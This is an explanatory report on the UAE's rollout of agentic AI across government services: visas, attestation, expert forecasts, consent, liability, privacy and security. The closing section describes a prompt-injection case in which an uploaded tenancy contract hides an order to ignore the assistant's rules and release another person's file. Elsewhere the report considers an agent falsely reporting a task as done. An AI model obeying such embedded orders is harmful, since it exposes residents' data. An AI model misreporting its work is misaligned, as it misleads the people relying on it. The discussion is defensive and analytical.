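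Her signature on that form deserves the most protection. If an agent with general permission to handle her move signed the form as soon as it arrived, she would be acknowledging receipt of her final wages, any payment for unused leave and her end-of-service gratuity (a lump sum based on length of service), perhaps before the money reached her bank. If the company then paid too little, it could use her acknowledgement against her. A well-designed agent would show her the amounts, check that they had arrived and only then ask her to sign.

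Employers cannot change the salary, job title or nature of the work without the employee's explicit written consent, as Ata reported in *Changing an employment contract in the UAE*. A change has no legal effect until the ministry approves it. An agent should therefore stop if the new contract lists a lower salary than the offer, even if every other field matches.

Workers and employers sometimes disagree about a job change. A worker can't get a new work permit for a year if she leaves during probation without proper notice, or if the Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation (MOHRE) upholds her employer's complaint that she was absent from work. If she thinks she was dismissed illegally, she can complain to MOHRE, which refers the case to court if it can't settle it. An AI agent could collect her payslips and messages as evidence, but faster coordination would not resolve the disagreement.

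An agent would also have to know which rules apply. GDRFA Dubai's *Transfer a residence to a resident working in private sector* seems to have been written for individual sponsors, because the documents it lists include the sponsor's own residence visa and a lease. It also lists a no-objection certificate from the current sponsor. If that requirement applied to companies, an old employer in Dubai could block a job change. An agent that took the title literally might ask a company for a certificate that the company does not have to give.

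### Why a certificate needs several stamps

The manager may also have to prove that she is qualified. Under the 2022 rules, jobs at the top two skill levels required a bachelor's degree, those at the next two a diploma, and those at the fifth a secondary school certificate. The UAE foreign ministry had to attest (officially certify) each one. Akhbrna's October summary mentions educational documents only "where necessary", so she should check whether she still needs hers.

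Suppose her degree is from a university in Manila. An official in Abu Dhabi has no way of recognising the registrar's signature, so a chain of offices vouches for it. The details vary by country, but the usual order is:

1. The university or an education authority confirms that the degree is genuine.
2. The foreign ministry of that country certifies the first office's signature or seal.
3. The UAE embassy there certifies the foreign ministry's.
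4. The UAE foreign ministry certifies the embassy's.

Each office certifies only the previous signature, which it can compare with a sample on file. The order is therefore fixed, so an agent can't save time by sending the degree to all four offices at once. Marriage certificates and other foreign papers usually follow a similar route.

Two federal ministries showed attestation services at Mira Lab. The foreign ministry's digital attestation of documents corresponds to the last step. The Ministry of Education offered attestation of what Ata calls "academic certificates". Al Bayan's Arabic term could also mean school certificates, which seems more likely because a separate ministry handles higher education. The higher education ministry showed only enrolment at universities and colleges. Visitors could therefore test part of the process, but neither report mentions a service for recognising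 foreign degrees, which is separate from checking that their stamps are real.

Attestation within the UAE is the easiest part for an AI agent to speed up. If a school or university keeps digital records, the ministry could check a certificate against them in seconds. The 2022 rules already exempted "state-issued" certificates, which presumably means those issued in the UAE.

An agent has much less influence in Manila. The Cabinet's data-sharing policy doesn't bind a foreign university, and Mira can't make a registrar open the archive or a foreign ministry clear its backlog. The agent could tell the manager which offices to use and in what order, fill in their forms, track the courier and remind her when an office hasn't replied. It could also spot problems before she posts anything, such as a mismatch in names. The 2022 rules required the certificate to bear the employee's name, so if she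 graduated under her maiden name and her passport has her married one, she may need another document to connect the two. Some universities and governments let outsiders verify certificates online, and an agent could use those services if the UAE accepted the result.

Someone changing jobs would benefit most from not having to repeat the attestation. If the manager's first employer in the UAE had her degree attested, the government should already have a record of it, and an agent could attach that record to the new application. She would have a problem if her new job required a degree and her old one had not. An agent that checked this before she resigned could give her months to get the degree attested in Manila, whereas she might have 30 days after the cancellation.

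## What experts told residents to expect and what had been delivered by late 2026

Some of the boldest forecasts for residents came from outside the government. Within days of the April announcement, Khaleej Times asked seven people who work with AI what the plan would mean for daily life. One of them, Hetarth Patel, works for WebEngage, which reposted the article on its website under his name as *Agentic AI to run 50% of UAE govt services*. The table compares each speaker's main forecast with the position in December 2026.

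| Speaker | Employer | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jessica Constantinidis | ServiceNow | Visa renewals start before residents remember them, through one point of contact | Dubai sends reminders; Mira opens in March 2027 |
| Sumeet Agrawal | Informatica, part of Salesforce | An "invisible government" handles licences and renewals in the background | Abu Dhabi's AutoGov comes closest |
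| Sid Bhatia | Dataiku | Processing takes minutes instead of days | True of some services |
| Karan Gupta | EY-Parthenon | One session is enough for a trade licence, visa renewal or medical appointment | Possible for some renewals in Ajman and Dubai |
| Vasudha Khandeparkar | None given | Villa permits and school choice get easier | No launch date |
| Hetarth Patel | WebEngage | Each ministry runs its own agents, and residents can reach a human | The Cabinet has approved a shared platform for agents |
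| Sam Tayan | Illumio | Connected systems need closer monitoring and control | The Cabinet has approved a security policy |

Six of the seven work for software or consulting firms that could sell to a project like this one. Several experts in later articles have a similar interest. In May The National interviewed the heads of Microsoft UAE and Presight, an Abu Dhabi AI company. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) lists both companies among the nine training partners that the government announced in November. The experts' forecasts could still be right, and after nearly eight months there is enough evidence to test some of them.

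### How invisible should a government be?

Agrawal expected "bureaucratic friction" to vanish because the system would anticipate what people need and do it in the background. The services that have opened so far mostly don't do this, because Ajman's licence agent and Dubai's visa assistant both need the customer to agree to a renewal first. AutoGov is the exception because it needs a driver's consent only once.

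Xavier Fresquet, who heads an AI centre at Sorbonne University Abu Dhabi, also used the phrase "invisible government" in an interview with The National. He wanted such a government to increase people's autonomy, which is hard without sometimes interrupting them to ask what they want.

Constantinidis promised one point of contact, with "all agencies coordinated behind the scenes". Mira is supposed to provide this, though only for federal services.

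Patel's forecast has been the most accurate so far. He told Khaleej Times that no single large AI system would replace government and that each ministry would run agents working as "digital coworkers". FedAI, the shared platform for federal entities' own agents, has much the same design. Patel also expected these agents to handle approvals as well as paperwork, but federal officials still haven't committed either way on approvals.

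The warnings in the article were brief. Tayan, whose company sells network security, said government systems would have to communicate faster and across more data sources, which makes it more important to see and control what they are doing. In October Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, described a federal "control tower" that sounds close to what Tayan had in mind. Emarat Al Youm reported that it records agents' actions and how they reach decisions, and that employees and AI systems can audit the records continuously. Patel added that residents would expect to know how the government makes decisions and handles their data, and to be able to escalate a problem to a person, which the government's design guide has since made an aim.

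### From five days to five minutes

The best evidence for Bhatia's forecast comes from the Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology. According to Technical Review Middle East's *Agentic AI cuts UAE industrial service processing to five minutes*, the ministry has redesigned 19 services for Mira and reports that processing times fell from five days to five minutes, with some procedures now instant. Investors say or type what they want to do, and the assistant identifies the transaction, retrieves and verifies the data, and helps complete it. Customers no longer have to fill in any of the 275 form fields previously required.

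These results are impressive, but the ministry measured them before opening the service to the public. It piloted the system in 12 of the country's largest factories, which probably have tidy records and employees whose job is handling permits. A small food workshop with an old address on its licence would be a harder test. The ministry also did not separate the time an official spends deciding from the time an application spends in a queue. Some of the services end in a halal certificate, which normally requires someone to inspect how the product is made. Five minutes may be realistic for the paperwork after that inspection.

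Other figures are more modest. Preparing an application for a customs exemption takes one minute instead of 15, a useful but small saving. The ministry expects to save its employees about 14,600 hours a year, roughly the work of eight full-time people.

The main part of the redesign is a package for industrial investors, which combined 15 services, according to the ministry's November figures. Two weeks later, visitors to Mira Lab could try 13. The ministry may have left two out of the trial.

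None of this helps someone renewing a visa. The nearest equivalent for employees is at the labour ministry, MOHRE, where software already does most of the work-permit checks. Rasheed reported in October that companies can also automatically get their work-permit quotas, which limit how many foreign workers they may hire. MOHRE presents its AI results as part of the Zero Bureaucracy programme, a separate drive to remove paperwork, and some of them predate the April plan. Faster permits in 2026 may therefore have had little to do with agentic AI.

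### Villas and schools

Khandeparkar gave Khaleej Times the most specific examples. Someone building a villa has to deal with the developer's guidelines, municipal approvals, several consultants and utilities such as Dewa, Dubai's electricity and water authority. If AI handled much of this in the background, the owner would know at the start whether the design followed the rules, how long approvals would take and where delays were likely.

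An early check would be more useful than a faster decision. If the system warned an architect that a wall was too close to the boundary, the architect could correct the drawing before submitting it. Amr Kamel, the chief executive of Microsoft UAE, gave The National the similar example of a permit application that identifies missing documents in advance.

Her other example was choosing a school. Parents could get a shortlist based on location, fees, available places and ratings from the KHDA, the authority that regulates Dubai's private schools. Making the shortlist requires no official decision, so an assistant could do it without new legal powers. Fees and ratings are already easy to look up. It is harder to find out which schools have a place in the right year group, because schools would have to keep sharing up-to-date figures.

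Both examples depend on Dubai's authorities, so the federal target doesn't require either. But in October the Dubai Future Foundation, a government body, started its own programme to assess hundreds of possible uses of agentic AI across 33 of the emirate's entities, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). Villa permits could well be among those uses.

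### Which services suit agents first

Jad Haddad, a partner at the consultancy Oliver Wyman, told Aletihad in May that he expected the biggest gains in widely used, rule-based services that require many documents and involve several government entities, Ibrahim reported. Immigration, licensing, permits, procurement and healthcare administration were likely early candidates.

Each part of the rule has a practical reason. A busy service repays the cost of building an agent sooner. Clear rules let an official check whether the agent got a case right. Software can read and compare documents much faster than people can. When several authorities are involved, the applicant often has to carry information from one to the next, as someone changing jobs does now.

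Experts expected healthcare to follow the same pattern, with agents working on insurance claims and staff licensing, and guiding patients to the right service, before they took any part in clinical decisions. The December trial, which included medical appointments and health professionals' licences, fits this forecast quite well.

Federal entities used similar criteria at their June workshop, according to Zawya. They considered how often people use a service, how many people benefit and who they are, and the likely effect on quality, cost and satisfaction. These criteria should make it harder for a ministry to reach 50% by converting services that hardly anyone uses.

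But the entities also assessed readiness, meaning whether a service already had well-documented procedures, current data and some automation. This favours services that already work fairly well. A visa renewal with clean records is ready for an agent, while a family whose documents come from three countries needs more help, and its case is much harder to automate. Haddad's point about several entities raises a similar problem, since the services that would gain most from coordination also have the most databases to connect.

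Khandeparkar told Aletihad that agents depend on structured workflows, trusted digital identity, connected platforms and reliable data. UAE Pass gives the country a good start on digital identity. Raymond Khoury of the consultancy Arthur D Little told The National that, to keep the public's confidence, the government should choose which tasks to give agents and leave others mainly to people. He also considered legal guidelines and strong cybersecurity essential.

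Presight told The National that it processes two million decisions a day within the UAE government. That would be 730 million a year, more than twice the 308 million digital transactions that federal entities completed in 2025. The company may also be counting work for Abu Dhabi, or counting each small check inside a transaction as a decision, so the figure isn't evidence that AI decides two million people's applications a day.

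Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thought a personal AI concierge able to deal with every government website on someone's behalf could arrive within a decade or sooner. Six months later the UAE launched Mira, which it called a "Government Concierge Agent", so his forecast may turn out to have been too cautious. But the December trial did not include renewing a driving licence, which was Daley's example.

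### The first four federal agents

The government launched its first agents at its May retreat, and they were for its own staff. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* gives the official account of whom each agent helps.

| Agent | Who uses it | What residents might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Teams that buy goods and services | Nothing directly |
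| Tax auditing | Staff who verify data and review taxes | Faster audits, for those who run a business |
| Customer happiness | Staff who answer the public | Quicker and better answers |
| Technical support | IT teams | Fewer or shorter outages |

The third agent may have helped residents without their knowing it, if an employee at a counter found the right rule in seconds instead of calling a colleague. Starting with employees is sensible because an experienced one can spot a wrong answer before it reaches the customer, while someone asking Mira directly may not be able to tell that an answer is wrong. The tax agent carries more risk, because a business owner could face a demand for money if the agent misread a record and the auditor trusted it.

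The government announced no figures for how much time the four agents save or how often they are wrong, so their effect on the public is hard to judge.

At the same retreat, Sultan Al Jaber, who runs the industry ministry and the state oil company ADNOC, said that ADNOC had more than 115 agents in areas such as human resources, finance and procurement. ADNOC had also trained 20,000 employees to build AI models for their own jobs, and 3,000 of these models were in use. The federal government was at a much earlier stage. ADNOC's experience shows that a large state organisation can use many agents internally, but it is limited evidence of how well agents would serve millions of members of the public, who don't have staff training or IT support.

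### What came of the 90 days

The 90-day exercise that 50 federal entities began in June was less demanding than it sounds. In Zawya's official account, it consisted of three phases:

1. exploring the options and selecting a service or operation
2. designing the new journey for its users
3. planning the implementation, including the application's requirements and the first execution plans

A ministry could complete all three on time and have a good plan but still no working agent. The same account, however, includes a promise that the chosen services would be "launched within the set timeframe". Officials may have used "launch" to mean starting a project, but most residents would take it to mean opening a service.

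The 90 days ended in September, and the government does not appear to have published a list of what the entities had launched by then. Aletihad reported that on 9 September the ministries' projects were still waiting for the next phase. Some entities may have opened services without a central announcement, so nobody outside the government can tell how many of the 50 met the deadline.

On 22 October the government opened a lab where ministries can develop agentic services and test them with customers. Al Bayan reported that the lab also approves services after checking that they are ready and that the user experience is good enough. It deals with problems customers find during testing and tries to bring the services to a common standard.

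The lab opened several weeks after the 90 days ended. Any ministry that met that deadline would have launched its service without this check, so delays to services may have been good for residents. A renewal agent that launches three months late does less harm than one that launches on time but rejects valid passports. The lab's effect will depend on whether it ever refuses a service, particularly when a minister's assessment rewards speed.

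The industry ministry's 19 services are the clearest result a federal entity has published so far, but they didn't come entirely from the 90-day exercise. Technical Review Middle East traces the work to customer councils that the ministry began organising in 2021. That preparation may explain how the ministry removed all 275 form fields, and why other ministries might not manage the same by March.

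### Training 80,000 employees

The Cabinet launched the training programme on 18 May. It covers 80,000 people, from ministers to new joiners, in every government entity, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. To finish by April 2028, the government would have to train about 3,500 people a month.

The government was still adding to the programme in late November. Its nine training partners are Microsoft, Presight, Etisalat, Inception42, ai71, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture. They will help run courses, labs and workshops at several levels, and the government is also developing a learning platform that uses agentic AI. Ata's report gives no count of the employees who had completed any training in the first six months.

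Several of the partners sell AI systems or the computing services that run them. They know their products well, which helps employees who have to use them, but they may be less keen to teach when not to use them. The government has a separate group of 17 technology partners for the wider project, according to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026).

This training affects residents directly. Khandeparkar told Aletihad that employees are best placed to catch what AI systems miss because "they know the edge cases". A clerk who has handled visas for ten years may remember that one country prints surnames first on its passports. An agent could see the reversed name and treat one applicant as two people. The training should teach employees to question an agent's output and give them the authority to overrule it. A short course on writing prompts would also count towards the 80,000, but would do much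 less to protect residents from such errors.

### Which targets a resident could check

The agentic AI strategy that the Cabinet approved in November has five numerical targets, including the 50% goal. Most of them depend on information only the government has.

| Target | What would show progress | Can a resident check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI in 50% of operations, services and procedures | A public list of converted services and a rule for counting them | Only one service at a time |
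| 80,000 employees trained | Regular totals and the content of the courses | No |
| At least 90% of AI systems on secure infrastructure | An independent audit | No |
| At least 50% less time for operations and strategy work | Waiting times before and after | Partly |
| 90% better quality and accuracy | Error rates before and after | No |

The time target is the easiest for the public to test. MOHRE now takes two working days to process a transfer permit. An employer could record when it applies and when the permit arrives, and a one-day wait would meet the target. One case proves little, but a newspaper, or a company that handles hundreds of permits, could collect enough dates to show a trend.

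The Cabinet's target covers the time the government takes to carry out operations and develop strategies, not the time a resident waits. A ministry could halve the time it spends working on each application and still leave it in a queue over a long weekend. Much faster internal reports could also offset slow permits if the government averages them together.

The deadline has also become slightly uncertain. In October Al Olama said that agents would provide half of federal services within the "next two years", which would mean October 2028 if counted from the day he spoke. The government's web page gives the deadline only as "by 2028". He was probably repeating the April wording, not announcing a delay, but an exact date would help residents hold the government to it.

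## Consent, privacy and correcting an agent's mistakes

Varghese described what agentic AI might do for residents but did not settle where people should step in or how anyone would review a wrong decision. The nearest thing to an official answer is a design guide for ministries, which the National Committee for Agentic AI launched in August 2026. The UAE Government links to it from the national portal and notes that it is available only in Arabic. That is reasonable for a guide for officials, but makes it harder for most foreign residents to find out what standard of service to expect.

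### What the guide requires

According to Al Bayan, which carried the state news agency's report of the launch, an assistant that follows the guide should:

- understand what the customer means before starting any procedure
- explain the steps and get the customer's approval before taking any action
- not ask for information or documents that the customer has already given to any government body
- take payment in a unified and secure way
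- keep the customer informed of what it has done and what still needs their attention
- protect the customer's privacy
- hand the request to a specialist employee when necessary
- give a clear result, and let the customer ask about it, correct it or object

The second requirement is the strongest protection in the list, but how much it protects people depends on what counts as an action. The nurse renewing her licence would soon press "yes" without reading if Mira asked her before each lookup, form and payment. If it asked only once, at the start, she might approve the renewal before seeing the fee. A sensible design would ask her once for permission to prepare the application and again before submitting it and taking payment, with the details and the total on the screen. The news agency's report does not show whether the guide covers this.

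It also matters whose approval the assistant needs. The guide refers to the customer, and when a company renews an employee's visa, the customer is presumably the company. An assistant could then follow the guide without asking the accountant in Dubai whether the details in her file are right.

Mohamed bin Taliah, who presented the guide's principles to ministries, told them that the government would judge an assistant only by whether it gets the service done, not by how many messages it exchanges with a customer. This is reasonable because people don't want a long conversation about a permit, but a team judged on completed requests also has a reason to cut the questions that would catch a mistake. In *Mira is a milestone*, Bin Bishr (2026) instead emphasised making sure that people control their AI agents.

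### What "human leads, AI enables" commits officials to

Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* (2026) presents the officials' motto as the operating principle of the project's strategic track, which covers work such as policy, foresight and government performance. Residents' transactions belong to a different track, so the motto's apparent promise that a person will make the important decisions may not cover them. The same article describes the wider project as aiming to carry out decisions in real time "without human intervention".

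The two statements are compatible if "leading" means setting the rules. A minister could approve the conditions for renewing a permit and let an agent apply them to every applicant without an official reviewing any of the files. The motto would be a stronger commitment if it meant that a named official is responsible for each kind of decision and can stop the agent. Officials at the August workshop also discussed frameworks for classifying tasks. A similar framework for the services track could determine which tasks need a person.

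*Human-centric AI*, an article in the Indian magazine The Week, reports that under the UAE's model officials still set priorities and exercise judgement over "consequential matters". It quotes no official on this and does not define "consequential". Refusing a residence visa would surely qualify, but an AED 300 late fine might not, even though that is a lot of money to a cleaner. When it discusses India, the article gives clearer examples of what worries people about these systems, such as an agent automatically cancelling a benefit or denying a pension.

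Consultants would limit an agent's independence according to risk. In Al Hammadi's *How Agentic AI could reshape government services in Abu Dhabi*, Mike Horseman, a partner at Deloitte Middle East, argues that an agent should have only as much independence as its task needs. Governments would also need clear rules on what an agent can do, when a person must approve, and how to record its decisions. Deloitte was showing its own AI products at the same event, but the advice is sound.

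Applied to residents' transactions, it might lead to the division below. No UAE authority has announced one like it.

| What the agent is about to do | Who should step in |
|---|---|
| Look up an expiry date | Nobody |
| Submit an application or pay a fee | The person making the request |
| Approve a renewal that meets fixed rules | An official, who checks a sample afterwards |
| Choose between two records that conflict | An official, before the agent continues |
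| Refuse an application or cancel a permit | An official, before the decision takes effect |

Sending every case to an official would have drawbacks too. Officials also make mistakes, and one who has to confirm hundreds of the agent's recommendations a day will probably stop reading them. Automatic approval means people with simple cases don't have to wait, and it gives officials more time for the rest.

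### Why long requests fail more often

An agent that handles each step well can still fail quite often over a whole transaction, because every step has to work. Suppose the nurse's renewal has six steps, and a failure in one does not affect the others. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, all six will succeed about 94.1% of the time (0.99⁶). These rates are invented, because the government has not published any for Mira.

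| Reliability of each step | Requests that succeed | Failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94.1% | About 5,900 |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | About 600 |
| 99%, with one retry | 99.94% | About 60 |

Even the failure rate in the second row, 600 in 100,000, could affect many people. If a tenth of the 308 million digital transactions that federal entities completed in 2025 were six-step requests, more than 180,000 requests would fail each year at that rate.

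The last row shows how much a second attempt can help. If a step fails once in 100 attempts, and the retry is independent of the first attempt, both fail only once in 10,000. But the agent has to notice that the first attempt failed. It will notice if a database does not respond, but perhaps not if it has copied the wrong passport number. Retrying a payment can also result in paying twice, if the first payment went through but the confirmation got lost.

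In practice, an agent's failures are rarely independent. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) showed this by testing customer-service agents. A language model played a customer who wanted, for example, to return an order, and the agent had to follow the shop's policy and use its software. The test then checked whether the shop's database ended up in the correct state. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt. If its failures had fallen at random, it would have completed only about 2% of the tasks eight times out of eight. It actually completed just under 25%, so it must have handled some tasks reliably while failing repeatedly at others.

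AI agents have improved a lot since 2024, and those scores don't show how well Mira will work. The pattern still matters to residents because it may not be visible in an average. A service could report 99% success while failing every time for one kind of family, perhaps those whose names are spelled differently on documents from three countries. Trying again would not help these families, so they would need a person to help them.

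Before opening a service, ministries could find such cases by running the same difficult request many times and checking the final records, as the researchers did. They should keep separate counts of tasks the agent says it couldn't finish and tasks it wrongly reports as done. If Mira stops and tells the nurse that it can't find her training certificate, the nurse loses a day or two. If it reports success after renewing the wrong licence, she may find out only when her hospital checks.

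### Getting a person to put it right

The guide's rules on handing a request to an employee, which are among its most useful, cover unusual cases and technical faults. The employee should receive the full details of the request and the steps already completed, so that the customer does not have to explain everything again.

A support centre employee could upload the nurse's missing certificate. But if the health ministry had refused her renewal, she would need someone with the power to change that decision, preferably someone who did not rely on the agent's summary alone. The guide provides for objections, but the news agency does not report who would hear them or how quickly.

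Either employee would need a good record of what happened. Horseman wanted every action by an agent to be explainable and auditable, and the federal "control tower" that Al Olama described should help auditors. The control tower would help the nurse only if she could see the part about her case, including which records the agent used, what she approved and which rule it applied. Officials do not appear to have promised residents that access, so residents would be wise to save the reference number and a screenshot of anything they approve through an assistant.

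She should also ask which authority holds the incorrect record. If an employee corrects her passport number only in the licence application, the old number could reappear at the next renewal.

### Challenging the decision

There appears to be no separate appeal route for decisions by AI agents, so residents would have to use the ordinary ones. The first is a complaint to the authority that made the decision. If that fails, the resident can ask a UAE court to annul the decision as unlawful, for example because the authority had no power to make it or misapplied the law. Federal procedure rules have generally allowed 60 days to bring such a case, from when the person learned of the decision. Some emirates, including Dubai and Abu Dhabi, have their own courts and procedures for claims against their government bodies. Early legal advice is worth getting after a refusal, particularly if a visa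 is about to run out.

If the law gives an official the power to refuse a permit, a lawyer might argue that an automated refusal is invalid because no official considered it. The authority could reply that the official made the decision in advance by approving the rules that the software applied. That reply is more convincing when the software applied a fixed rule, such as a minimum deposit, than when an AI system weighed up the file.

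Many of an agent's mistakes would not produce a decision. If Mira told the accountant's employer that it had submitted her visa application when it had not, there would be no refusal to annul. The company would want the late fines cancelled and perhaps compensation, which is a matter of liability.

### Who is liable?

No official statement about the project appears to assign liability for an agent's error. As a general principle, UAE civil law requires anyone who harms another person to make good the damage. A resident harmed by an error could try to rely on this principle against a public body, but would have to show who caused the harm.

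It could be difficult to establish who is responsible for a mistake. If a visa application failed because one authority held an old passport number, a shared component on FedAI missed the mismatch, and Mira reported that everything was fine, each body could blame another or the company that built the component. The Week lists this among the risks of agents that act across several systems, and says the UAE's answer is to make individual ministries and federal entities responsible. That helps, but being responsible for running a project does not automatically mean having a duty to compensate someone.

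Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* reports a more practical proposal from Aben Pagar, who heads digital risk consulting at the firm Konexo. He said each AI system should have a designated owner responsible for its performance, risks and compliance throughout its life. People should also be able to get an explanation of decisions influenced by AI and, where necessary, challenge them. Pagar praised the ambition of governments in the region but thought many of their governance frameworks were stronger as strategy than in daily practice. A designated owner would at least give residents one place to complain, and the ministries could then agree on how to divide the cost of a mistake.

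The Cabinet may have dealt with part of the problem in November, when it added a section on buying AI to the federal government's financial policies, as Gulf News reported. Such rules could determine whether a supplier reimburses a ministry for faulty software, but they would not necessarily give the resident anything.

An operator might try to avoid blame for an agent's mistake by blaming the agent. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In a small 2024 case, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. The ruling has no force in the UAE and concerned a company, but its reasoning would also suit a government assistant. Bin Taliah described the real change as moving the burden of carrying out a service from the customer to the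 government. It would be inconsistent with that change to leave the customer with the losses when the government makes a mistake.

### What the data protection law leaves out

The UAE's main data protection law, Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021, gives people the right to see and correct their personal data and to object to automated decisions that have legal consequences or seriously affect them. Someone refused a permit by an AI agent would want these rights.

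However, the law does not apply to government data or to government authorities that control or process personal data. As passed in 2021, it would not help the nurse against the health ministry or the accountant against the ICP. It does cover many private companies, so the accountant might use it against an employer that mishandled her passport copy. Later amendments may have changed the law, so it is worth checking for them before relying on it.

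Residents do have some other protection. The 2021 cybercrime law punishes people who break into government systems, and a 2019 law restricts the disclosure of health information. Dubai Media Office says the Cabinet's data-sharing policy is meant to safeguard privacy and information security. But a government policy is mainly a set of instructions to officials, and it is unclear whether a resident could enforce this one.

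Sharing records also creates a privacy problem that good security cannot solve. The principle of collecting data once does not specify how many purposes the government may use it for. A resident who books a medical appointment through Mira may not expect the booking to affect a visa decision. The authorities could address this by giving each agent access only to the records its task requires, and by telling people which records it used.

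Pagar expects data protection to become the foundation of AI governance in the region. In the UAE, that would probably require extending some of the 2021 rights to government services or writing similar ones into the rules for Mira. Middle East AI News reports that the government has created a federal authority for AI and data. That authority might be a natural place to send complaints if the government gave it that job.

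### One assistant with access to many records

Mira has access to records from across the government, which is convenient for residents but also makes it a target for thieves. The risk isn't entirely new, since UAE Pass already opens many services, but an intruder currently has to know where to look. With Mira, a single sentence might be enough to request someone's documents or start cancelling a dependant's visa.

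The simplest attack would be to impersonate the resident. A caller who claims to be from a bank or the police might persuade the nurse to approve a UAE Pass login on her phone, and the login would then appear valid to Mira. Spoken requests are also risky because AI can imitate voices, so a familiar voice should never be enough to prove identity.

Attackers could also try to trick the assistant. Pagar warned that cyber risk now includes the manipulation, misuse and unintended behaviour of AI models. For example, someone could upload a tenancy contract with a hidden order to ignore the assistant's rules and release another person's file. A human clerk would not see the order, and would ignore it if they did, but a language model can mistake it for a genuine instruction. The best defence is to limit what the assistant can do, so that the part that reads contracts cannot open other people's files.

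The separate checks in the National Zero Trust Security Policy should help with this kind of attack. The Cabinet approved the policy in November, along with a National Cybersecurity Index and a framework for managing cyber crises, but the official announcement gives only their names. Even a strict policy would protect less well against impersonation, because a request that the nurse has been tricked into approving can pass every technical check.

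Hosting the systems within secure government infrastructure makes the UAE less dependent on a foreign company's decisions, but it does not stop a fraudster who has logged in as the nurse, or an official who looks up a neighbour's records out of curiosity.

A few ordinary precautions would probably do more against impersonation. Mira could ask for fresh proof of identity before cancelling a permit or sending documents to a new address. It could also notify people through a second channel whenever someone acts in their name, and delay the most serious changes for a day so they have time to object. Banks use similar measures for large transfers. The delay would slow some transactions, which officials with a target of cutting time by 50% may be reluctant to accept.
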